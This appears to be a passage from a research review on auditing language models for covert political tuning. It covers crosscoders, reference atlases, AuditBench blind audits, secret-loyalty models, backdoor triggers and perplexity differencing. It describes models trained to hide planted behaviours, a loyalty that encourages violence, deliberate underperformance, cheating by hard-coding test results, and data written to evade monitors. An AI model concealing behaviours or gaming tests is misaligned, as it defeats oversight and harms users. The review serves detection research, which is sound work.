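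### Political features in Qwen and Llama

Jiralerspong and Bricken mainly compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, made by the American company Meta, with Qwen3-8B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Among the features reserved for Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Its automatic description mentioned only the subjects of Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists and religious groups. Steering showed that the feature corresponded to the Party's side of these issues.

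Without steering, Qwen declined to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When Jiralerspong and Bricken subtracted the feature, Qwen described largely peaceful protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. When they added it, Qwen wrote that the government's policies had aimed at "maintaining social stability and national unity".

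Three narrower features in Qwen concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. Adding the Hong Kong feature changed Qwen's answer to "What's on your mind?" to one that described the model as "loyal to the country and the people". Adding the lending feature produced praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad.

The features reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally suggested Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. Adding the feature at half its highest natural strength made Llama rank the United States first in economic power, military power, democracy and several other fields. Subtracting the feature had no interpretable effect.

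Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the main Chinese feature and the American one on 30 prompts each, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. To rule out a general propaganda or patriotism feature, they also asked the models about other countries. Qwen brought up the Communist Party, and Llama praised the United States when asked to describe Italy.

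The Italy and India tests are weaker evidence than the subtraction tests on Qwen because Jiralerspong and Bricken used five times the feature's highest natural strength for Italy and ten times for India. Llama's answers became repetitive, and steering this strong can force a subject into any answer. Subtracting the Chinese feature at half its natural maximum turned Qwen's defence of Beijing's policy in Hong Kong into an account that mentioned prosecutions of journalists and pressure on the press. This suggests that the feature influences Qwen's ordinary answers.

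In a separate comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Adding the feature produced propaganda-like answers, and subtracting it removed censorship. The DeepSeek model is built on a Qwen3 model, so it may have inherited the feature. The result shows that the method works with a different reference model, but it is not independent evidence about a second Chinese developer.

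### How reliably the features appeared

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the comparison between Llama and Qwen, varying the number of reserved features and the random starting point. They also trained one standard crosscoder.

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | Found in 3 |
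| Taiwan (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Found in 2 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Found in 2 |
| Chinese lending (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Found | Found in 2 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Not found | Found | Found | Found in 2 |
| Hostility toward opponents of conservative values (Llama) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Found in 1 |

The standard crosscoder found only one, broader version of the Communist Party feature, which responded to text about authoritarian governments including China and North Korea. It ranked 1,898th for exclusivity, so an auditor who checked only the top thousand features would have missed it. The new design's advantage is a little less clear than it appears in the table, because in one of its three 5 per cent runs, the feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken counted as Communist Party alignment had a similarly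 broad description.

The narrower rows matter most for the tax chatbot, because a slant against one party's tax plan is more like the Taiwan feature than like general support for a government. An auditor should train several crosscoders and shouldn't clear the model after a single run that finds nothing.

The feature in the last row is the closest to party politics. It responded to rhetoric that casts the media, Democrats, elites and technology companies as enemies of conservative American values. Steering with it had no clear effect, so there is no evidence that Llama is biased towards such rhetoric, and the model may only detect it.

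### Sorting through thousands of features

Very few of the features were political. After discarding features that never responded to anything or had no clear description, Jiralerspong and Bricken had 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 to flag those related to harmful or concerning content, and it flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. Most of these concerned violence, sexual material, hacking and similar subjects.

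The flagging instructions mentioned bias, censorship and manipulation but not party politics. A feature about a tax plan might look harmless and never reach a human reader, so an auditor would have to rewrite the instructions to suit the suspected slant. Earlier research had also led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features, so the better example of an unexpected discovery is a feature in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright as a reason not to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

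Many flagged features seemed to be false alarms. The sets reserved for Llama and Qwen both contained features for hacking and violence, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models reach the same refusals by different internal routes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found another possible cause in an experiment with artificial data, where a concept that both models had but used at different times appeared as an exclusive feature in each. The political features are more likely to reflect a real difference between the models because they had no such duplicates. Llama had no exclusive feature for Chinese government narratives, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism.

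Comparing models through conversation also turns up irrelevant differences. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an AI agent that writes prompts, sends them to two models, and reports consistent differences in their answers. It rarely reported a difference when the two models were identical. When it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, its most interesting findings included a preference for a different method of computing Fibonacci numbers and greater use of emojis. When it compared Gemma with a version deliberately modified to assume its user is a woman, it reported that the modified model wrote shorter, plainer answers but did not detect the assumption about gender.

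### What a difference between two models can mean

Even a well-tested exclusive feature does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party's positions even though it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

The feature's presence also does not show how it got there, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about that. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to follow Chinese regulations, which would not be covert. The feature could also have come from the training text, without any political decision by the company. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answers with state-scripted news alone, and state media is common in some of the web text that developers collect. Li and colleagues found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, the highest share among the languages they mention.

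The American feature in Llama probably has a similar innocent explanation, since American writing is plentiful online. Comparisons between models from rival countries may routinely find a national feature in each model. Comparing two models also cannot show which one is unusual, so an auditor needs more than one reference model to determine that.

### A feature library built from several models

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare each new model with a panel of four. They first train one dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, on all four panel models together:

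*z* = *E*(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄), and *hᵢ* ≈ *Dᵢz* for each panel model *i*.

*E* is the part of the network that turns the four models' activations into a single list of amounts, one for each feature. Researchers interpret the features once and can reuse the descriptions in every later audit.

When a suspect arrives, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same neutral text and leaves the atlas unchanged. The auditor fits only a new dictionary *D*\*, by linear regression, to predict the suspect's activations *h*\* from the panel's amounts. The part that this prediction misses is the residual,

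*r* = *h*\* − *D*\**z*.

The atlas shows how strongly the suspect model uses each familiar feature. A second, smaller sparse autoencoder then finds features in the residual, and these features may be unique to that model.

In principle, this could detect a slant made entirely of familiar concepts. Suppose a neutral question about the tax plan produces a contempt amount of 0 in the panel models and 2 in the suspect. The amounts *z* come from the panel, so *D*\**z* includes no contempt, and twice the contempt direction remains in *r*. This works only if the neutral text used for the fit contains little about the plan. Otherwise the regression could fit the contempt as part of how the suspect represents the plan, and the slant would disappear from the residual.

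Wu and Che started with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, so that each omitted model could serve as a suspect. The atlas without Qwen left 73 per cent of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, and the atlas without Mistral left 59 per cent of Mistral's.

Much of these large residuals consists of things that the atlas reproduces badly for any model, rather than anything unusual about the suspects. Even when Qwen was on the panel for the other atlas, 53 per cent of its variance remained unexplained. When Qwen was left off the panel, replacing its activations with the atlas's version disturbed its next-word predictions about seven times as much as when it was included. An auditor could check whether a suspicious feature reflects the atlas's general weaknesses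 by running the same analysis on a panel member and seeing whether the feature turns up there too.

### Three planted objectives

To test the method on known behaviours, Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three objectives in separate copies of Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, and to insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. They collected answers that displayed each objective along with ordinary answers, trained the second dictionary on the residuals from both, and ranked its features by how much more active they were in answers that displayed the objective.

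A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs, three on Mistral and three on Qwen. Each run covered all three objectives. Wu and Che also tried two existing methods on Mistral.

| Method | Training needed for each new suspect | Average rank of the planted objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the suspect alone | 400 million tokens | 12 |
| Standard crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 |
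| Atlas and residual | A fit on 52,622 tokens, plus 360 transcripts | 1 |

The atlas takes much less compute for each new model, once someone has trained it on 150 million tokens. Its practical advantage in accuracy is smaller than the ranks suggest, because with any of the three methods a person could read the top 20 of a dictionary's thousands of features in a few minutes and find the planted objective.

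Wu and Che then combined the six most distinctive features into one direction and suppressed it while the models wrote. At the strongest setting, the planted behaviour fell from 100 per cent of the relevant answers to none. It did not appear in the control answers at any setting. Suppressing the direction only while the models read the prompt had no effect, so these features seem to act during writing. Wu and Che note that such interventions can make answers generic, so they treat this as a way to diagnose the behaviour, not repair it.

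The test was easier than a real audit because the auditors already had prompts that triggered each objective, and anyone who read the answers would have noticed the mousse. The experiment therefore shows that the method can locate a known behaviour inside a model, but not that it can discover an unsuspected one. A political slant may also be harder to separate from ordinary answers than an invented brand name. Wu and Che suggest testing models that researchers have tuned to frame a chosen subject in a particular way, but leave this to future work because it requires careful labelling of what counts as a shift.

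### The political direction in Qwen2.5

Wu and Che also looked for political features in Mistral and Qwen2.5 without planting anything. For each model, they compared 96 answers on political subjects with 96 neutral answers about institutions. The two atlases contained similar features for civil liberties, public order, media regulation and elections, but the residuals differed more. Qwen's contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, election irregularities and arguments that put law and order ahead of individual rights.

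They again combined six features into a direction and suppressed it while Qwen wrote its answers. The share of answers in which Qwen refused to engage with a political topic fell from 100% to 64%. On a separate set of social questions, the share that emphasised law and order over individual rights fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather hardly changed.

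These results are good evidence that the direction influences how Qwen handles the tested subjects. They are weaker evidence of how slanted Qwen is in general. Each measure used 20 prompts, chosen so that Qwen refused or emphasised law and order every time, so the shares could only fall. Qwen answered each prompt 50 times, but 1,000 answers to 20 prompts are much less informative than answers to 1,000 different prompts.

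The control prompts were also far from politics. They show that Qwen could still write code, but not whether the intervention removed a particular slant or disrupted its political answers more generally. Suppressing a random direction of the same size and testing neutral political questions would help distinguish these possibilities. Wu and Che withheld the prompts, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the subjects are sensitive. Other researchers can request them but cannot freely check whether the wording encouraged the answers.

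Mistral also had a political cluster, on subjects such as denying protest permits in the name of public order. Political features in the residual are therefore not unique to Qwen or to Chinese models, and finding some in a suspect model is not enough to distinguish it from other models.

### How the choice of panel affects the result

The panel for the Qwen audit consisted of Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, all developed in the West. Qwen's political cluster is unusual relative to those four models. Wu and Che point out that a panel with more closely related models might absorb the same cluster into the atlas. Adding another Chinese model could therefore make the finding disappear without any change to Qwen. The cluster's absence from the four Western models is also not evidence that anyone at Alibaba deliberately put it in Qwen.

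A slant that every panel member shares is harder to deal with, because the atlas treats it as normal. Rozado found that most of the chatbots he tested scored left of centre. If all the reference models lean left on taxation, the residual may not show that the suspect does too, even if its developer secretly trained it to. A chatbot tuned to be more balanced could look more suspicious, because its answers would differ from the panel's.

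The auditor of the tax chatbot should therefore use reference models with different political leanings, including any available models from the same family as the suspect model. Repeating the audit with one reference model removed at a time would show which findings depend on a single model. If the hostility to the tax plan is unusual compared with every set of reference models, an odd choice of references is unlikely to explain it. If it no longer appears unusual when one particular model is included, the auditor should test that model and the suspect model with questions about the plan and check whether they share training data or a base model.

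## Blind audits of models with planted loyalties

In many of the tests described so far, the auditors already had clues to the planted behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose their hostile words after reading the planted model's answers, and Wu and Che started with prompts that brought out each planted objective. A blind audit removes that advantage. One team trains a behaviour into a model without telling a second team what it is. The second team gets the model, a fixed set of tools and a limited budget, and has to name the behaviour. The first team can then score the guess, and repeating the audit with different tools shows how much each tool helps.

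Anthropic introduced this kind of audit for language models in 2025. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Four teams investigated the model knowing nothing about its objective or training, and three found the objective.

### AuditBench and its two political models

Human audits are slow to repeat because people who have learned what was planted in a model can't audit it blind again. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which starts each audit with no memory of the last one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four different ways, to make 56 models.

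Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost every conversation. Others appear only when a particular subject comes up, and two of these are plainly political: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and scepticism toward AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific laws. Neither is partisan, but like the tax chatbot's slant, both would rarely show up in ordinary conversation.

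Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had displayed it. The other half learned from 6,000 example conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model to hide its behaviour. The milder method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model to imitate evasive answers. The stronger one, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

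The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every audit, it could chat with the model under investigation and add to that model's system prompt. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of every model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

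This scoring is generous because wrong guesses aren't penalized and every model tested had a hidden behaviour to find. The success rates therefore measure how often a tool helps to uncover a real behaviour, but not how often it would lead an auditor to accuse an innocent company.

### What the tools added to ordinary chat

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. It reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery and self-promotion.

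Three further black-box tools change the way the investigator prompts the suspect. Prefilling supplies the first words of the suspect's answer. User sampling makes the suspect write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion drops the conversation format and has the suspect continue raw text. None of these helped when the investigator operated them itself. They worked much better with scaffolding, in which a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results together.

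| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools. Two were a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens. Another two steered the suspect model, one toward honesty and the other toward how it answers when the first words of a confession are written for it. The fifth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain words. The table compares the average success rate of the five tools with that of chat alone.

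| How the suspect learned and hid its behaviour | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations, SFT | Almost none (both about 34%) |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations, KTO | 3.8 points worse |

Results differed greatly between the tools, which the averages don't show. Activation oracles and steering based on confessions each beat chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest group of models. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little overall, and steering toward honesty cut the success rate across all models to 22.3 per cent.

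### The model that opposed AI regulation

White-box tools did much better than chat alone on one of the political models, which was sceptical of AI regulation. In the version trained on documents, with the scepticism hidden using SFT, the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with the activation oracle.

The sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a subject to ask about. It returned features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, even though the prompts were general questions about the model. The investigator then asked about AI policy and noticed that the model was more critical of AI regulation than of regulation in other areas. An auditor of the tax chatbot would hope to find the slant the same way, by seeing features related to tax and then asking the chatbot about tax.

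Inspecting the model's internals was much better than ordinary chat at finding the behaviour, but no better than scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. Those two methods each found it in 15 of 16 audits without looking inside the model.

This model was also an unusually favourable case because it was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had set aside for developing their tools. They used those models to choose settings, such as how many of the autoencoder's features to filter out, so the tools may do less well at detecting a political slant that was not in those models.

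### The model that favoured Russia

The Russia model seems to have been harder to catch through conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the models that often did not show the behaviour when prompted normally, which left the investigator with nothing to recognise.

A subtle preference limited to foreign policy is hard to find with general questions about a model's habits. Even an investigator who asked about Ukraine might mistake a mild lean toward Moscow for an attempt at balance. Asking the original Llama model the same questions would make the lean easier to see, but AuditBench's investigator could question only the model being audited.

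### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

The success rates understate the quality of the evidence that some tools produced. The investigator never used plain text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Scaffolding helped partly because it ran completions automatically.

Other tools misled the investigator. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the investigator followed up these false leads. Petri, an automated tester, caused a similar problem. It had already run conversations with each suspect, mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries questioned the suspect about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found a model's habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for investigators with chat alone, but found a planted concern for animal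 welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

Sometimes the investigator had relevant evidence but drew no conclusion from it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

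A more capable investigator would probably lose less of this evidence. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. The low scores for white-box tools therefore partly reflect one small model's limited skill at investigating.

### Why documents are easier to audit than demonstrations

How a model learned its behaviour affected audit success more than most of the tools did. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of audits on models that learned the behaviour from documents and were trained to hide it with SFT, and in 82.6 per cent when KTO was used instead. Its overall rate across the four equal-sized groups was 58.0 per cent, so it must have averaged about 31 per cent on models trained on demonstrations.

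This is probably because document-trained models can describe their behaviour more easily, which is also the likely reason rank-one truncation worked far better on them. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own strange behaviour may produce another one when asked to continue a piece of text.

If the company in the tax example trained its chatbot on demonstrations and also trained it to deny the slant, the chatbot would most resemble the hardest group in AuditBench, the models trained on demonstrations with KTO. On those models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

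The effect of KTO on the white-box tools is surprising because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to resist questioning and prefilled answers but did nothing to hide the behaviour from a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle. One possible explanation is that the investigator still had to confirm every internal clue in conversation, which is harder when the model reveals less. The behaviour may also have become less visible in the activations. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

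### Models loyal to one politician

A developer can make a loyalty harder to find by limiting it to a few users. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested models that encouraged violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user held extreme views and wanted to help that politician. In such conversations, the three main models did this about 70 per cent of the time. They almost never did it for other politicians or with moderate supporters of the same one.

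Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. At the lowest level, the auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next level, they knew that the objective was a loyalty. Above that, they also knew either what triggered the loyalty or whom it served, and at the highest level they knew both. They used five fixed techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and conversations in which the model wrote both sides. They collected 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

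Before the auditors knew the politician's name, they detected nothing in 3,150 responses from seven models, even though a third of the prompts drew on knowledge of what triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the name, their best result was 17 per cent (5 of 30 responses), from asking one of the models directly. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 34 per cent. Most other combinations of model and method still gave zero.

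Petri, which can adapt its questions during a conversation, did not reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician's identity and the condition. Even then, it raised false alarms. The smallest loyal model showed the behaviour in 40 per cent of Petri's conversations, while its untrained version gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent. Conversation alone can apparently lead small models to support extreme acts, even when they have no loyalty to the person who benefits.

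Comparing politicians gave clearer evidence. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of one loyal model with four other politicians' names. The five fixed techniques gave positive results in 18 per cent of responses for the politician the model was loyal to, and in 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor of the tax chatbot could make the same comparison with the rival party's plan, and would have only a handful of parties to try. Guessing an unusual condition would be much harder, because each combination of party and condition needs its own set of conversations.

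### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of planted conversations in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

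Even the single correct hit in the bottom row would have been enough to start an investigation. However, the numbers are too small for reliable percentages. The monitor also probably missed many planted conversations, since a random hundred from the first set would contain about 12 and only 5 received the top rating.

The method would probably work less well on political tuning. A conversation that encourages political violence is obviously alarming, but the dry economics answers that shifted GPT-4.1 in the experiments by Graham and colleagues would look like acceptable training data. A monitor would have to read many answers together and check whether they consistently favour one side. Lamerton and Roger also point out that an attacker can write training data specifically to get past a monitor.

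### Hostility toward a named person

Besides facing secret conditions, auditors may lack training data and a reference model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied auditors in this position who have a model's weights and know what type of behaviour worries them. Its benchmark contains roughly 800 models with planted behaviours. Some are hostile to Elon Musk whenever he is mentioned, a design that Petrowitsch and colleagues later copied.

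Hostility to Musk took hold in all six original models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the strongest version of each, 55 to 100 per cent of answers about Musk were negative, compared with at most 3 per cent of answers to prompts that were not about him.

Most of the other planted behaviours in ToxScreen depend on a trigger, such as the word "pls" in the prompt. To find the trigger, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 set-ups and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real trigger and instead produced strings that broke the model's safety training in general.

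No such search can find a trigger for the Musk models, because they respond to the subject of the conversation rather than a particular string. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark because an auditor has to suspect the target already.

That may overstate the difficulty for a famous target. If 55 per cent of answers about Musk are hostile, five separate questions about him have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one hostile answer. Testing a thousand public figures would take 5,000 questions, which an automated tester could easily ask. Asking another model the same questions would show whether the hostility is unusual, since ordinary models also criticise controversial people. Inspecting the weights would save more work if the target were somebody no tester would think to include.

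A slant may also spread beyond its intended target. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden. Phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. Lamerton and Roger's main models were far more selective because their training included conversations about other politicians in which the model refused to help. An owner who omits such conversations might therefore leave evidence of the slant across a wider range of prompts.

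Planting hostility also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 points on three other standard tests. An unusual TruthfulQA score could prompt a closer look, but Hughes and colleagues measured the change against a clean model with otherwise identical training, and an outside auditor would rarely have such a model.

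### Adding a reference model to the audit

Perplexity differencing gives the investigator something to compare the suspect with. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. At one in twenty, it is 20.

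The auditor collects about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary web pages, code and other text, and has the suspect continue each one for up to 100 tokens. The auditor then calculates

*s* = PPL(reference) − PPL(suspect)

for each continuation and reads those with the highest scores. Suppose the tax chatbot wrote a sentence calling the tax plan reckless, with a perplexity of 2 for the chatbot and 20 for the reference. Its score of 18 would put it far above a sentence about cooking that both models found equally likely.

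In AuditBench, an investigator given the top-ranked texts succeeded in about 73 per cent of audits, more than with any tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tried. Its average on models trained on demonstrations must have been at least 46 per cent, which is what it would have been if the investigator had found every behaviour learned from documents. Using an unrelated model, OLMo 3 7B, as the reference worked almost as well as using the original Llama. The method needs token probabilities, which many chatbot services do not provide, but it does not need activations.

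Perplexity differencing can also be run in reverse, to look for texts that the original model was likely to write and the suspect model was not. On the Russia model, this turned up several texts that mentioned the United States. They are a useful clue to the subject, but an auditor would need to ask further questions to connect them with a preference for Russia.

The results may also mean that models with planted behaviours are too easy to catch. Most of the 76 models tested produced their supposedly hidden behaviour in response to unrelated openings.

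Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* tests more directly whether it helps to have the original model for comparison. The researchers altered a model's answers in small ways under certain conditions, for instance by making them about 10 per cent longer or changing the number of spaces used to indent code. An AI investigator that could question both the original and the altered model almost always did better than one that could question only the altered model.

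For example, in one pair of audits, the investigator with both the original and altered models noticed the changed indentation. The investigator with only the altered model reported that nearly every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby. That may well have been true, but without the original for comparison, the investigator could not know that the habit was unrelated to the alteration.

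Comparing a model with a reference also reveals differences that nobody intended. This may be why the same kind of agent missed the assumption about gender planted in a Gemma model. Google DeepMind argues that the fault lay in the model, because its training had side effects more noticeable than the planted behaviour. A real political audit would face the same difficulty, since companies change many things between versions.

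These agents read only the models' answers. Google DeepMind also cites *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing* (Kempf et al., 2026) as evidence that black-box comparisons can compete with methods that examine internals. An auditor should therefore have a language model compare the two versions' answers before paying to train a crosscoder.

### Modifying the suspect to expose its behaviour

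An auditor with access to the weights can also modify the model and observe the effect. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the adapter that Goel and colleagues had trained to make fine-tuned models reveal their hidden topics. Their main version used almost 600 models with known behaviours, including backdoors, harmful roles and rare quirks. When they attached the adapter to AuditBench's models and gave the result to the investigator, the investigator succeeded in 59 per cent of audits. In their comparison, the next-best tool reached 53 per cent and the best of the other white-box tools 44 per cent.

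The 59 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the 58.0 per cent for scaffolded text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, but Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used the earlier models. Their result still shows that access to the weights can at least match the best questioning, even when a model has learned to deny its behaviour.

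The adapter also produces false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to underperform on purpose, taken from a 2025 auditing game in which ten detection methods had failed to identify such models. With the adapter, these models reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers, but AuditBench models with no such training also did so in 15.8 per cent. An admission of political bias obtained this way would justify further checks but would not prove the bias.

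The adapter also works less well on behaviours the model already had when the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviours, it gave correct reports in 22 and 26 per cent of answers when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, but in 8 and 10 per cent when the behaviour was already present. A slant from pretraining might be similarly hard to elicit.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports success on the hardest kind of AuditBench model. Its experiments used seven smaller models, built on Qwen3-14B, that had been trained on demonstrations and then trained with KTO to hide their behaviour. One opposed AI regulation, but none was loyal to Russia. The researchers trained part of that model and part of the original Qwen3-14B on 200 answers that dismissed safety checks and called for advanced AI to be released quickly. The model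 that opposed regulation learned the new behaviour more readily, and the difference was clearest when they trained 10 to 20 per cent of the adapter's parameters.

An auditor could likewise train the tax chatbot and a reference model on hostile answers about the same party's health policy and compare how readily each adopts them. But the AuditBench experiment does not rule out an innocent explanation, because a model that had already learned to discuss AI laws neutrally might also learn faster than the original Qwen. The researchers also selected models that displayed their behaviours clearly, and they did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

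### When looking inside beats questioning

The evidence on white-box methods appears to conflict. Minder and colleagues built an agent that used activation differences, and it identified the subject of fine-tuning far more often than an agent that could only chat. The white-box tools in AuditBench, however, barely improved on chat even in the easiest group.

One likely reason is that Minder and colleagues gave their agent a comparison between the suspect model and an earlier version of it, whereas AuditBench's white-box tools examined the suspect alone. A sparse autoencoder lists the features active in the suspect, most of which would also be active in any similar model. Perplexity differencing succeeded, which fits this explanation because it uses a reference model and doesn't use activations. An auditor who has to choose may learn more from a good reference model than from examining the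 suspect's internals in detail.

Concealment training probably also explains some of the gap. Sheshadri and colleagues trained every AuditBench model to hide its behaviour, while most of the models that Minder and colleagues examined had no such training.

How useful inspection is also depends on what the auditor already suspects. Someone who suspects the tax chatbot of favouring a party can ask matched questions about both parties' plans, and the answers are direct evidence of any slant. Inspection is more useful when the auditor doesn't know the subject of the slant, as with the AI regulation model, or when the slant appears only under conditions that nobody would think to try.

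Lamerton and Roger's models are a good test of that last case, but the two researchers did not try white-box methods on them. They think such methods may work better, citing research by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues, however, found that the internal direction for a behaviour often did not match how a planted backdoor produced it, so a probe for hostility could miss a backdoor that makes a model hostile.

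None of these audits used a model trained to favor one party's policies in ordinary answers. A test closer to the tax chatbot case would mix a few hundred slanted demonstrations into a large general training run, give the same capable investigator either white-box tools or scaffolded questioning, and include models with no slant. Without the unslanted models, a regulator would be unsure how much weight to give an accusation, even if the investigator had a high success rate.

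## From a detected difference to a finding of covert tuning

An auditor who finds something odd inside a chatbot still has to establish four claims before calling it covert ideological tuning. Each claim depends on the one before. An auditor who is 90 per cent sure of each, given the earlier ones, is only about 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
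|---|---|---|
| The model has changed or is unusual | Earlier versions, reference models, dated logs of answers | Chance, or a poor choice of reference model |
| The difference is political | Matched questions about both parties, steering, control models | More training on the subject, without a preference |
| Somebody intended it | Training data, reward instructions, internal messages | A side effect of training for something else |
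| The company concealed it | Published behaviour rules and release notes, compared with internal records | The company disclosed the change, or never noticed it |

Inspecting a model's internals helps mostly with the first two claims. Even for those, finding political structure is not enough, because a partisan direction can exist before a company does any fine-tuning. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version and reports that alignment training left the model's partisan structure intact.

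A chatbot's denial that anyone has tuned it doesn't help assess the fourth claim, because the model may have no information about its training.

### Innocent causes of a political shift

Training a model to score true statements above false ones can also lead it to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones on average. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models this way on four sets of facts, using three sizes of the open model Pythia. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size.

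Fulay and colleagues removed the few explicitly political examples from the training data. They also tested whether true and left-leaning statements merely share a style, such as fewer negations, by training a crude model that uses only short runs of words. Style could explain the result for one of the four datasets but not for the others, so the cause is still unknown.

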